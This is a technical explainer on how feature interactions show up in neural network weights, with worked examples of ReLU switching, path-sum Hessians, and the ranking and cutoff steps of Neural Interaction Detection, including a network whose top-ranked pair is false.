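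The larger weight matters so little because its input acts as a switch. In ReLU(10x₁ + x₂), the sign of x₁ almost always decides whether the unit is on. x₂ adds its own value to the output when the unit is on and nothing when it is off. The interaction is this switching of x₂'s effect, so its strength depends on x₂'s weight. Raising the weight on x₁ to 100 would make the switch slightly sharper but would not make x₂'s effect any larger.

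The result doesn't depend much on using a quadratic. We can instead measure the pure interaction defined by König and colleagues, which is the part of the unit that no sum of separate functions of the inputs can fit. Its standard deviation rises by 34% when one weight goes from 1 to 10, so it still follows the minimum of the weights much more closely than their geometric mean.

### What happens when both weights double

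Doubling both weights of a ReLU unit with no bias doubles its output for every input, since ReLU(2t) = 2·ReLU(t). It also doubles every mixed difference and the minimum of the weights.

For a smooth unit, by contrast, the interaction for small changes near a point where φ″ is not zero is w₁w₂φ″, so doubling both weights roughly quadruples it. The rescaling in Lin and colleagues' multiplication gate relies on this.

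This holds only while the pre-activation stays in a region where φ″ is nearly constant. For example, a softplus unit might have no bias and two equal weights, with both inputs moving from −1 to 1. Doubling the weights from 0.1 to 0.2 almost quadruples the mixed difference, from 0.0100 to 0.0397. Doubling them from 10 to 20 only about doubles it, from 18.6 to 38.6, because softplus is close to ReLU at this scale. The mixed difference of a sigmoid unit cannot exceed 1 in absolute value, so beyond some point larger weights add almost nothing. The minimum therefore suits ReLU units better than smooth ones.

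Proportional growth has another advantage for ReLU networks. If we double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. Tsang and colleagues' full score, which multiplies the minimum by a measure of the unit's influence on the output, also stays the same. It would double if it used the product of the two incoming weights instead of the minimum.

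### Units that are always on or always off

The formula for β₅ assumes that the bias is zero. With a bias b, the pre-activation over the square ranges from b − |α₁| − |α₂| to b + |α₁| + |α₂|. If b is at least |α₁| + |α₂|, the pre-activation is never negative, so the unit is always on and linear over the square. Its inputs then do not interact there, however large the weights are. If b is at most −(|α₁| + |α₂|), the unit is always off and outputs zero.

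Between these extremes, the interaction weakens gradually. The table below gives β₅ for a unit with both weights equal to 1. Negative biases give the same values as positive ones of the same size.

| Bias | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β₅ | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 |

The minimum of the weights is 1 in every case. A score from weights alone can even put two units in the wrong order. ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ + 25) scores 100 times as high as ReLU(0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂), but over this square only the second unit makes its inputs interact. A NeurIPS reviewer similarly objected that Persistence Interaction Detection (PID), another method that scores interactions from the weights, does not account for ReLU blocking some of the paths to the output.

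The range of the data matters as much as the bias. When x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, for example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) equals x₁ + x₂, so the inputs don't interact. *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) points out that in a ReLU network, every unit from the second hidden layer onward receives only non-negative numbers, so any such unit with non-negative weights and bias is linear. Belrose and Rigg's formulas for the best quadratic approximation with normally distributed inputs accordingly use the mean and covariance of the inputs as well as the weights and bias.

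Units also affect the comparison. If we record a distance in metres instead of kilometres, its weight must be 1,000 times smaller to give the same function. The minimum may then fall by a factor of 1,000 even though the interaction is the same, so it is best to put all inputs on a common scale before training.

When a unit has more than two inputs, the others act like a bias that varies from case to case. For example, in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 10x₃), with all three inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, x₁ and x₂ can move the unit across its kink only when 10x₃ lies between −2 and 2, which is a fifth of the time. Averaging over x₃ makes the unit a smooth function of x₁ + x₂ whose slope rises evenly from 0 at −10 to 1 at 10. Its second derivative is 1/20, so the coefficient of x₁x₂, given by w₁w₂φ″, is only 0.05. Without x₃ it would be 0.6, but the minimum of the two weights is 1 in both cases. The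 minimum can greatly overestimate the interaction between two inputs with small weights if another input to the unit has a large weight.

Always-on and always-off units can be common. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, call them stably active and stably inactive, and remove or merge them to make networks smaller. They trained classifiers on one set of handwritten digits and two sets of small photographs. On average, 32% of the hidden units in the digit classifiers and about 41% and 42% in the photograph classifiers were always on or always off across the training set. Only about 1% of these units changed state on new images. The networks had hundreds or thousands of inputs, so the percentages may differ in a network with ten inputs.

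Serra and colleagues also found that an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the error during training, makes such units more common. Tsang and colleagues train their networks with the same kind of penalty.

Always-off units can still have large weights, even though the penalty should shrink them because they no longer affect the error. When Serra and colleagues ranked all the connections in a network by absolute weight, some of those of always-off units were at around the 99th percentile. They found this in networks of different sizes and with different amounts of the penalty.

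In the first hidden layer, a simple calculation can find these units. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to bound a unit's pre-activation. The lower bound is the bias plus the smallest value each weighted input can take over its range, and the upper bound uses the largest values instead. If the lower bound is at least zero or the upper bound is at most zero, we can leave the unit out of the score. In later layers the bounds become loose, because the calculation ignores that the units below depend on the same inputs.

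Bounds alone don't identify units that switch only on rare inputs, but running the data through the network can help identify them. Plate and colleagues looked for units that were on, or off, for at least 90% of sampled inputs. They changed the biases of many of these to make them permanently on or off, and merged units that behaved nearly alike. In networks that modelled biomass gasification, the share of variance explained fell only from 0.9998 to 0.9994. In networks fitted to a bumpy function of two inputs, it fell from 0.9997 to 0.9875, so even units that rarely switch can matter.

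## How do paths through the weight matrices show which inputs can interact?

A hidden unit in the first layer can make two inputs interact only if both have nonzero weights into it. In a deeper network, two inputs can also interact at a unit in a later layer that receives neither of them directly. To track where inputs can interact, Tsang and colleagues represent the network as a graph, with a vertex for each input and hidden unit and an edge between two vertices wherever the weight connecting them is nonzero. A path follows edges upward through the layers, and an input reaches a unit if at least one path connects them.

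The output is not a vertex in this graph. Every input that matters reaches the output, so meeting there tells us nothing.

For example, take a network with four inputs, three units in the first hidden layer and two in the second:

| Unit | Layer | Value | Inputs that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | φ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | x₁, x₂ |
| B | 1 | φ(x₃) | x₃ |
| C | 1 | φ(x₄) | x₄ |
| D | 2 | φ(A + B − 1) | x₁, x₂, x₃ |
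| E | 2 | φ(B + C − 1) | x₃, x₄ |

The output is y = D + 2E. The inputs x₁ and x₂ meet in layer 1, at unit A. The input x₃ first meets other inputs in layer 2, where it meets x₁ and x₂ at D and x₄ at E. The paths from x₄ join those from x₁ and x₂ only in the output.

In a larger network, we can compute the last column by matrix multiplication. If we replace every nonzero weight with 1 and multiply the matrices, each entry of the result counts the paths from one input to one unit. Here the row for D is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the row for E is (0, 0, 1, 1).

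### Every interaction has a common unit

Tsang and colleagues prove that if a set of inputs is an interaction of the network, then all of those inputs reach at least one common hidden unit.

To prove this, suppose that no hidden unit is reached by every input in a set I. Then each unit in the last hidden layer misses at least one input in I. We can sort these units into groups, putting each one under the first input in I that does not reach it. The output is a bias plus a weighted sum of the units, so we can add it up group by group:

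y = bias + Σ (weighted sum of the units in group i), summed over the i in I

The units in group i do not depend on xᵢ, so neither does their sum. (If a group is empty, its sum is zero, and the bias can go into any group.) Therefore y is a sum of functions that each leave out one input in I, so by definition I is not an interaction.

Four inputs form eleven sets of two or more. In the example, the proposition leaves only five of them as possible interactions: {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. With ReLU as φ and inputs that are each 0 or 1, the output is

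y = x₁x₂x₃ + 2x₃x₄

so all five really are interactions. The inputs x₁ and x₄ both interact with x₃ but not with each other.

The proposition can also rule out an interaction among three inputs even when every pair of them interacts. In ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₂ + x₃) + ReLU(x₁ + x₃), each pair of inputs feeds a common unit, but no unit receives all three, so there is no interaction of order 3.

The proof holds for any φ, as long as the output is a plain sum of the last layer's units. If the output were a classifier's probability instead of its logit, the squashing function would act as one more unit that every input reaches, and the proposition would not rule out any interactions.

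### Why a common unit does not prove an interaction

The converse of the proposition is false, because the interactions from two units can cancel, as in ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, where t is a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. Tsang and colleagues consider exact cancellation "highly unlikely in practice", but near-cancellation is more likely. If the second unit's outgoing weight is −0.9 instead of −1, the sum is 0.95t + 0.05|t|. ReLU(t) alone is 0.5t + 0.5|t|, so the second unit removes nine tenths of the interaction. Training may even favour such pairs of units when the true function is additive in x₁ and x₂, because any remaining interaction is then an error, and training reduces errors.

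In ReLU networks, the converse can also fail without any matching weights, because some units can be always on or always off. For example, the second-layer unit ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + 1) is always on, and ReLU(−ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1) is always off. Both stay that way under small changes to the weights and biases.

Software that computes derivatives automatically makes the same one-sided error. When most entries of a Hessian are zero, a program can save time by first finding which entries might be nonzero. It does this by tracking which inputs each intermediate number depends on. Hill and Dalle (2025), in *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger*, note that this method is "blind to accidental cancellations": if two intermediate numbers are equal, it still treats their difference as depending on the inputs. *asdex* (2026) describes a similar tool, which may list entries that are zero but never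 misses a nonzero one. This is the right way to err when computing derivatives, because an extra entry only adds computing time, while a missing one can make the results wrong. But an extra interaction would mislead someone trying to understand the model.

### The interaction as a sum over paths

For a smooth φ, we can calculate exactly how much each unit contributes to an interaction. Let aₖ be the pre-activation of unit k and hₖ = φ(aₖ) its value. By the chain rule,

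∂hₖ/∂xᵢ = φ′(aₖ) · ∂aₖ/∂xᵢ

Differentiating again, this time with respect to xⱼ, gives two terms:

∂²hₖ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = φ″(aₖ) · (∂aₖ/∂xᵢ)(∂aₖ/∂xⱼ) + φ′(aₖ) · ∂²aₖ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

The term with φ″ is the interaction that unit k creates. The term with φ′ passes on interactions from the layers below, since aₖ is a weighted sum of the units there. In the first hidden layer, the φ′ term is zero because aₖ is a weighted sum of the inputs themselves.

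An interaction created at unit k is multiplied by a weight and a slope φ′ at each step on its way up. These are the same factors that multiply a small change in hₖ. By the time it reaches the output, the interaction has therefore been multiplied by ∂y/∂hₖ, and adding up all the units gives

∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = Σₖ (∂y/∂hₖ) · φ″(aₖ) · (∂aₖ/∂xᵢ)(∂aₖ/∂xⱼ)

where k runs over every hidden unit in every layer. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, prove this formula by induction over the layers. They use it to bound how sharply a classifier's output can curve, and from that to prove that small changes to an image cannot change its classification.

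With one hidden layer, the derivatives in the formula are just weights. If vₖ is the weight from unit k to the output, and wₖᵢ is the weight from input i to unit k, then

∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = Σₖ vₖ · φ″(aₖ) · wₖᵢwₖⱼ

In a deeper network, each derivative is a sum over paths. To get ∂aₖ/∂xᵢ, we multiply together the weights along each path from input i to unit k and the slopes φ′ of the units it passes through, then add up the products. Doing the same for the paths from unit k to the output gives ∂y/∂hₖ. The products can be positive or negative, so paths can cancel each other.

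Each term of the interaction therefore combines three paths. One path runs from each of the two inputs to a shared hidden unit where φ is curved, and the third runs from that unit to the output.

We can check this on the example network. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use φ(a) = a², remove the biases and set all four inputs to 1. The pre-activations of A, B and D are then 2, 1 and 5. The slope of φ is 2a, and its second derivative is always 2.

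Inputs x₁ and x₃ meet only at D. The path from x₁ to D passes through A and contributes 1 · 4 · 1 = 4, and the path from x₃ to D passes through B and contributes 1 · 2 · 1 = 2. The weight from D to the output is 1, so the interaction is 1 · 2 · 4 · 2 = 16. The table lists the result for every pair. Units B and C each receive one input, so they create no interactions.

| Pair | Created at A | Created at D | Created at E | Total |
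|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 20 | 32 | 0 | 52 |
| x₁, x₃ | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| x₂, x₃ | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| x₃, x₄ | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| x₁, x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂, x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paths from x₁ and x₂ first join at A and then continue to D, whose curvature makes the inputs interact again. More of their interaction comes from D than from A.

Contributions from different layers can also cancel. Suppose we change the A-to-D weight from 1 to −1 and set x₁ = x₂ = ½ and x₃ = √3. Unit A contributes −8 to the interaction between x₁ and x₂, and unit D contributes 8, so the total is zero. The total is not zero at most other points, so the pair still interacts.

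Some smooth activation functions, including the sigmoid and softplus, are analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point. With these functions, if two inputs meet at a unit that leads to the output, weights and biases drawn at random from a continuous distribution make them interact with probability 1, though possibly very weakly. This is because the second derivative of the output with respect to the two inputs is an analytic function of the weights, biases and inputs together, so it is either zero everywhere or nonzero almost everywhere. It is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights makes the inputs interact. Training does not draw weights at random, but it would have to reach a very special set of weights to remove an interaction completely. The argument fails for ReLU, which is not analytic, and units that are always on or always off are counterexamples.

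### The input decides which paths are active

The weights and biases of a trained network are fixed, but the slopes φ′ and curvatures φ″ depend on the input. The graph therefore shows which paths exist, and the input determines how much each path contributes.

This is easiest to see with ReLU, whose slope is 1 when a unit is on and 0 when it is off. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) calls a path active if every unit along it is on. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, use this to write the output of a ReLU network as a sum over paths. Without biases, it is

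y = Σ (product of the weights along the path) · (1 if the path is active, 0 if not) · (the input where the path starts)

Biases add paths that start at hidden units. If the same paths were active for every input vector, y would be a weighted sum of the inputs, and the inputs would not interact. Inputs interact in a ReLU network because changing one can switch another's paths on or off. Between switches the network is linear, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists. The formula with φ″ is therefore useful only for smooth activation functions.

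In the example network with ReLU, the mixed difference for x₁ and x₃ is 1 when both go from 0 to 1 and x₂ is 1. With the same weights but x₂ at 0, unit A stays off, so the path from x₁ is never active and the mixed difference is 0.

Hill and Dalle similarly distinguish between global and local patterns of dependence. A global pattern includes every dependence that can occur for some input, while a local pattern includes only those that occur at one particular input. Local patterns are more precise, but finding them requires running the network, and they may not hold for the next input. The graph of nonzero weights gives a global pattern.

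### Why dense networks need strengths

The example network has many missing edges, but a trained network usually has almost none. In their experiments on functions of ten inputs, Tsang and colleagues use networks with hidden layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units. If no weight in such a network is zero, every unit in the first hidden layer receives all ten inputs, so the inputs in each of the 1,013 possible sets of two or more share a unit. The proposition is still true, but it doesn't rule out any interactions.

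A dense network can still be close to additive. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) describes a training penalty on departures from additivity and tracks how much each input of a dense network interacts during training. On the California housing data, the interaction involving location was large, but the penalty reduced it easily because the network learned nearly additive substitutes. Interactions between occupancy and income kept returning. Such a penalty can change how strongly inputs interact without removing any edges from the graph.

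We therefore need to know how strong the paths are as well as whether they exist. The network with ten inputs has 10 · 140 · 100 · 60 · 20 = 168 million paths from its inputs to its output, too many to list, but matrix multiplication can add them up. Singla and Feizi compute the derivatives of each layer's pre-activations from those of the layer below, multiplying by one weight matrix and one set of slopes at a time. They do the same from the output downward to get its derivatives with respect to the units.

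This calculation gives the interaction at one input. To get a number that holds for all inputs, we can replace the slopes and curvatures with their largest possible values. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, bound the curvature of a whole network in this way. For a single pair of inputs and one hidden layer, the same step gives

|∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ| ≤ M · Σₖ |vₖ| · |wₖᵢ| · |wₖⱼ|

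where M is the largest absolute value of φ″, which is ¼ for softplus. If the right-hand side is tiny, the interaction is weak for small changes in the inputs, wherever they start. A large value proves much less. For a softplus unit with all weights equal to 1 and a bias of 10, the bound is 0.25, but the interaction at x = 0 is only about 0.00005. Sharifi and Fazlyab get tighter bounds by working out the range of pre-activations that the inputs can produce and using the largest curvature within that range. This requires the biases and the range of the data as well as the weights.

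Another approach is to remove the weak edges. *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced PID, divides the absolute value of every weight by the largest one in the network and keeps only the edges above a threshold. A high threshold makes the graph sparse again, so many sets of inputs no longer have a common unit. However, the proof now applies only to the reduced network. The original may have interactions that the reduced one lacks, because many weak edges can add up. For example, a hundred identical units with outgoing weights of 0.01 have the same combined effect as one such unit with an outgoing weight of 1.

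A threshold can also give different graphs for the same function, because dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Gonon and colleagues point out that this rescaling also preserves the product of the weights along a whole path from input to output. A measure of strength should therefore include the weights above a unit as well as those below it. Tsang and colleagues' score does this by using the unit's aggregated weight, a sum over all its paths to the output.

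## How are interactions ranked from the weights?

Tsang and colleagues' Neural Interaction Detection (NID) ranks possible interactions by a score computed from a trained network's weights. At each unit in the first hidden layer, it multiplies the smallest weight from the interacting inputs by the unit's aggregated weight, which measures how much the unit can affect the output. The aggregated weight is based on an older method for measuring the importance of single inputs.

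### Earlier ways of reading the weights

In 1991, G. David Garson proposed a measure of each input's importance in a network with one hidden layer. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, by Kingston, Maier and Lambert, explains the calculation. For each path from an input through a hidden unit to the output, we multiply the absolute values of the two weights. We then divide each product by the sum of the products for that hidden unit, which gives the input's share of the unit. An input's importance is its average share over all the hidden units.

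Beck's software manual, *Package 'NeuralNetTools'*, gives an example with two inputs and two hidden units. The weights into the first unit are 1.49 and 0.16, so the inputs' shares are 90% and 10%. The weights into the second are −0.19 and −0.16, so the shares are 54% and 46%. Averaging the shares across the two units gives the inputs an importance of 72% and 28%.

The weights from these units to the output, −0.52 and 0.81, don't affect the result because a unit's outgoing weight appears in all of its products and cancels in the division. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* gives the formula in this simplified form. A hidden unit that barely affects the output therefore counts as much as one that largely determines it. In Beck's example, the first unit has a bias of 13.12. If φ is the sigmoid and the inputs lie between −2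 and 2, this unit's value is always above 0.9999, so neither input changes it much.

Garson's measure also ignores signs. Kingston and colleagues point out that an input may raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. These effects partly cancel, but Garson's measure adds their absolute values. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) tested several measures on simulated data where the true importance of each input was known. The best measure kept the signs and added up the products. Its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's measure, which ecologists used most, did worst.

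However, keeping the signs can hide an interaction. In Lin and colleagues' multiplication gate, the weights from u into the four hidden units are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the outgoing weights are positive for the first two units and negative for the last two. The signed products add up to zero for both u and v, so the signed measure would give both inputs an importance of zero, even though the output is approximately uv.

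Ecologists also looked for interactions by drawing the network. In a neural interpretation diagram, each line's thickness shows the size of a weight and its colour shows the sign. Özesmi, Özesmi and Tan, in *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend looking at the hidden layer to see how inputs interact, but they consider diagrams with 20 or more variables too complicated to be useful. In 2002, Olden and Jackson introduced a randomisation test that can simplify a diagram by removing weak connections. The test retrains the network many times on shuffled outputs to find how strong a connection can become by chance.

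Kingston and colleagues add the rule that two inputs interact if their weights into the same hidden unit have opposite signs. But weights with the same sign also create interactions, as in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

*Artificial neural networks for linkage analysis of quantitative gene expression phenotypes* describes a method for pairs of genetic loci (positions in the genome). The method computes the correlation between the two loci's weights across the hidden units of the next layer. A strong positive correlation counts as evidence that the loci reinforce each other, and a strong negative one as evidence that they oppose or complement each other. But the correlation is zero in the multiplication gate, even though the inputs interact, and it can be 1 in a network without activation functions, even though no inputs interact.

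### The steps of NID

NID works as follows:

1. Train a feedforward network with an L1 penalty on its weights.
2. Compute the aggregated weight z of each unit in the first hidden layer.
3. At each of these units, multiply z by the smallest absolute weight from the inputs in a candidate set.
4. Add up the results over the units to get the set's score.
5. Sort the sets by score and choose where to cut off the list.

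To compute the aggregated weights, we replace every weight above the first hidden layer with its absolute value and multiply the matrices from the output downward:

z = |wʸ|ᵀ · |W⁽ᴸ⁾| · |W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾| ⋯ |W⁽²⁾|

The result is one number for each first-layer unit. In Tsang and colleagues' network, 16.8 million paths lead from the first hidden layer to the output, but multiplying by one matrix at a time takes only 21,200 multiplications.

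If wₖᵢ is the weight from input i to first-layer unit k, the score of a set I is

ω(I) = Σₖ zₖ · (smallest |wₖᵢ| for i in I)

The minimum is a good choice because the interaction at a ReLU unit depends mostly on its smaller weight. Units with more influence on the output count for more in NID because, unlike Garson's measure, it does not divide by a total for each unit. Computing the scores from a trained network requires no data.

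If we only want interactions between pairs of inputs, we can score every pair. *Are gene-by-environment interactions leveraged in multi-modality neural networks for breast cancer prediction?* (2024) describes doing this for a network with 345 genetic and non-genetic inputs, which form 59,340 pairs.

### Why z bounds a unit's influence

If the slope of φ never exceeds 1 in absolute value, changing a first-layer unit's value by δ changes the output by at most z|δ|. ReLU, softplus and the sigmoid meet this condition.

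To prove it, change the value of unit i by δ and keep the rest of the first layer fixed. The pre-activation of unit j in the second layer changes by wⱼᵢδ. Since φ cannot magnify a change, the unit's value changes by at most |wⱼᵢ||δ|. Unit k in the third layer receives a weighted sum of such changes, so its value changes by at most

Σⱼ |wₖⱼ| |wⱼᵢ| |δ|

Each further layer multiplies by the absolute values of its weights and adds up the results. At the output, the sum over all paths from unit i is zᵢ|δ|.

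Some activation functions have slopes slightly above 1. The slope of SiLU reaches about 1.1, so the bound needs an extra factor of 1.1 for each hidden layer above the first. This factor is the same for every first-layer unit, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

With one hidden layer, we can also bound the interaction itself, provided that the slope of φ is always between 0 and 1. With p for a unit's starting pre-activation, and s and t for what the changes in x₁ and x₂ add to it, the unit's mixed difference is

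[φ(p + s + t) − φ(p + s)] − [φ(p + t) − φ(p)]

Both brackets lie between 0 and t, so their difference is at most |t| in absolute value. If we group the terms the other way, the same argument gives |s|. The mixed difference is therefore at most the smaller of the two. When each input changes by 1, s and t are the unit's two weights. Multiplying by the outgoing weights and adding up the units gives

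|Δ| ≤ Σₖ zₖ · min(|wₖ₁|, |wₖ₂|)

The right-hand side is the pair's NID score, so in a network with one hidden layer, a pair with a low score cannot interact strongly when each input changes by 1 or less, although a pair with a high score may not interact at all.

In a deeper network, the score no longer bounds the interaction, because two inputs with a score of zero can still interact in a later layer. Tsang and colleagues score only the first hidden layer to keep the search small.

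### Separating main effects from interactions

Two inputs can also get a high score because each has a large main effect. For example, the unit ReLU(5x₁ + 5x₂ + 10) is always on if x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. The inputs therefore do not interact, but the pair scores 5 if the unit's aggregated weight is 1. In *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) object that existing interaction rankings in general pick out pairs of inputs that are each important separately.

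Tsang and colleagues' solution is to give each input a small network of its own:

y = (main network applied to all inputs) + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ)

All the parts are trained together. Each function gᵢ is a network with three hidden layers of ten units. It can fit any curve in xᵢ reasonably well, but it cannot create an interaction because xᵢ is its only input.

The L1 penalty applies only to the main network, so training can reduce the penalty by moving main effects into the one-input networks. In the example, g₁ and g₂ can learn 5x₁ and 5x₂, and the shared unit's weights can then shrink to zero. However, the one-input networks can also absorb part of a real interaction if a sum of separate curves fits it closely.

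### Searching for larger interactions

The number of possible sets grows too quickly with the number of inputs to score them all, so NID takes only one set of each size at each first-layer unit. It starts with the two inputs that have the largest absolute weights, then takes the top three, and so on up to all of them. With thirty inputs and 140 units, this gives at most 4,060 sets instead of over a billion.

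These are the highest-scoring sets of each size at that unit. For example, the smallest weight in any set of three inputs can be no larger than the unit's third-largest weight.

But the best sets at each unit may not have the highest total score over all units. Suppose two units have incoming weights of (1.1, 1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9, 1, 1.1), and each has an aggregated weight of 1. The best pair is {1, 2} at the first unit and {3, 4} at the second, each with a score of 1. The pair {2, 3} would score 0.9 at both units, for a total of 1.8, but it isn't a candidate at either one. It appears only as part of the larger candidates {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}.

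NID adds to a set's score only at units where the set's inputs have the largest absolute incoming weights, which favours larger sets. For example, suppose three units, again with aggregated weights of 1, have incoming weights of (1, 1, 0.9), (1, 0.9, 1) and (0.9, 1, 1). Each pair has the two largest weights at only one unit, so it scores 1. The triple {1, 2, 3} counts at all three units and scores 0.9 at each, or 2.7 in total. NID ranks the triple first and can then drop the pairs, since an interaction among three inputs implies that every pair of them interacts.

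Tsang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take a set of d inputs, and suppose NID proposes all d of its subsets of size d − 1. If every unit that proposes one of these subsets also proposes the full set, and gives it more than 1/d of the subset's score, then the full set outranks at least one of the subsets. This is because each unit proposes at most one of the subsets, so the full set's total score is greater than the average total score of the subsets.

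This advantage can also produce false interactions. If we replace each 0.9 in the example with 0.4, the units look more like three separate pairs, but the triple still ranks first, with a score of 1.2 against 1 for each pair. Tsang and colleagues report that NID often mistakes pairs that share inputs, as in x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, for a single larger interaction. They don't know whether the search fails to separate the pairs or the network itself has learned a larger interaction.

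### Choosing a cutoff

The scores give an order, but they don't tell us how many of the interactions are real. To choose a cutoff, Tsang and colleagues train a second model that can contain only the interactions they put into it:

c(x) = Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ gₖ′(the inputs in the k-th interaction), for k = 1, …, K

Each gᵢ and gₖ′ is a small network, and all of them are trained together. With K = 0, the model has only main effects. Tsang and colleagues then add interactions from the top of the ranking until the error on held-out validation data stops falling. In their experiments, they stop when this error is as low as the original network's.

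On the California housing data, the first interaction added is between longitude and latitude, and it reduces the error considerably. The median number of interactions kept is two.

This cutoff depends on what counts as a plateau in the error. Chen and colleagues object that users of interaction rankings generally have to choose the threshold arbitrarily. Their method, Diamond, aims to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false interactions among those reported. It adds a dummy copy of every input, called a knockoff, to the data. Knockoffs have the same correlations as the real inputs but provide no further information about the output. Any interaction that involves a knockoff is therefore false, and the scores of these interactions indicate how high false ones can rank.

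Knockoffs did not work with the unmodified scores from existing methods, because pairs of real inputs tended to score differently from pairs with a knockoff. Chen and colleagues therefore removed the part of each score that came from the inputs' separate effects. They tested Diamond on Tsang and colleagues' ten functions, with twenty irrelevant inputs added, and kept the false discovery rate at their target of 20%. Diamond also worked with scores computed from a network's weights.

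### A network whose top pair is false

A small network shows how NID's ranking can go wrong. It has four inputs, two ReLU units in each of two hidden layers, and no biases:

A = ReLU(2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.1x₄)

B = ReLU(0.2x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

C = ReLU(0.5A + B)

D = ReLU(B)

y = C − D

The aggregated weight of A is 1 · 0.5 + 1 · 0 = 0.5, and that of B is 1 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 2. The minus sign in front of D disappears because we take absolute values. For the pair {2, 4}, the smaller weight is 0.1 at A and 0.2 at B, so the score is 0.5 · 0.1 + 2 · 0.2 = 0.45. The table gives the scores of all six pairs.

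| Pair | Score from A | Score from B | Total | Do the inputs interact in y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {3, 4} | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| {1, 2} | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | Yes |
| {2, 4} | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.45 | Yes |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No |
| {1, 4} | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | Yes |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

To see which pairs really interact, note that A and B are never negative, because ReLU never is. The pre-activations of C and D are therefore never negative either, so C = 0.5A + B and D = B. Subtracting gives

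y = 0.5A = 0.5 · ReLU(2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.1x₄)

B reaches the output along two paths, one through C and one through D, and they cancel exactly. The top-ranked pair is false, and x₃ has no effect on the output. A randomly chosen true pair ranks above a randomly chosen false pair with probability 5/9, barely better than guessing.

The cutoff would not fully correct this. Suppose the network has learned the true function perfectly. We first add {3, 4} to the additive model, which doesn't improve it. If we stop as soon as the error fails to fall, we never reach {1, 2}. If we continue until the model does as well as the network, we find {1, 2}, but {3, 4} stays above it on the list.

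### Would signed weights do better?

In this network, keeping the signs would solve the problem. The signed path sums are 0.5 for A and 1 − 1 = 0 for B. With these in place of z, {1, 2} scores 0.75, {2, 4} and {1, 4} score 0.05 each, and the three false pairs score zero.

But now give D a bias of −1 and leave all the weights unchanged. D becomes ReLU(B − 1), and the output becomes

y = 0.5A + min(B, 1)

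With x₁ and x₂ at 0, moving x₃ and x₄ from 0 to 1 gives a mixed difference of −1, so these inputs now interact strongly. The signed path sum for B is still zero, so a signed score would miss the interaction. Since the two networks have the same weights, no score based on weights alone can be correct for {3, 4} in both.

Taking absolute values makes the bound z|δ| hold for every input and every choice of biases. Signed paths cancel only if the units along them have matching slopes, and the slopes depend on the inputs and biases. But the bound can be far too high, as it is for B in the original network.

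When the slope of φ is always between 0 and 1, we can find a tighter bound. Let s be the signed path sum of a unit. Its positive paths add up to (z + s)/2, and its negative paths add up to (z − s)/2 in absolute value. The output is most sensitive to the unit when all the paths of one sign are fully active and the others are off. Its sensitivity is therefore at most the larger of these two numbers, which is

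(z + |s|)/2

For B, this gives a bound of 1 instead of 2. In the network with the bias, the output changes by 1 for each unit of B while B is below 1, so we cannot reduce the bound further without using the biases. In the original network, {3, 4} would still rank first, with a score of 1.

NID also doesn't account for cancellation between first-layer units, so it gives x₁ and x₂ an interaction score of 2 in ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), even though this expression simplifies to x₁ + x₂, in which the inputs don't interact.

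### How much the L1 penalty helps

Tsang and colleagues use the penalty partly to remove paths that contribute little. In the original four-input network, the absolute weights add up to 10.3. Removing B and D reduces the total to 5.1 and leaves the output unchanged. Training can also make this change gradually, because multiplying all the weights into B by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 steadily lowers the penalty without changing the output. A network trained to the minimum of the error plus the penalty would therefore not contain this cancellation.

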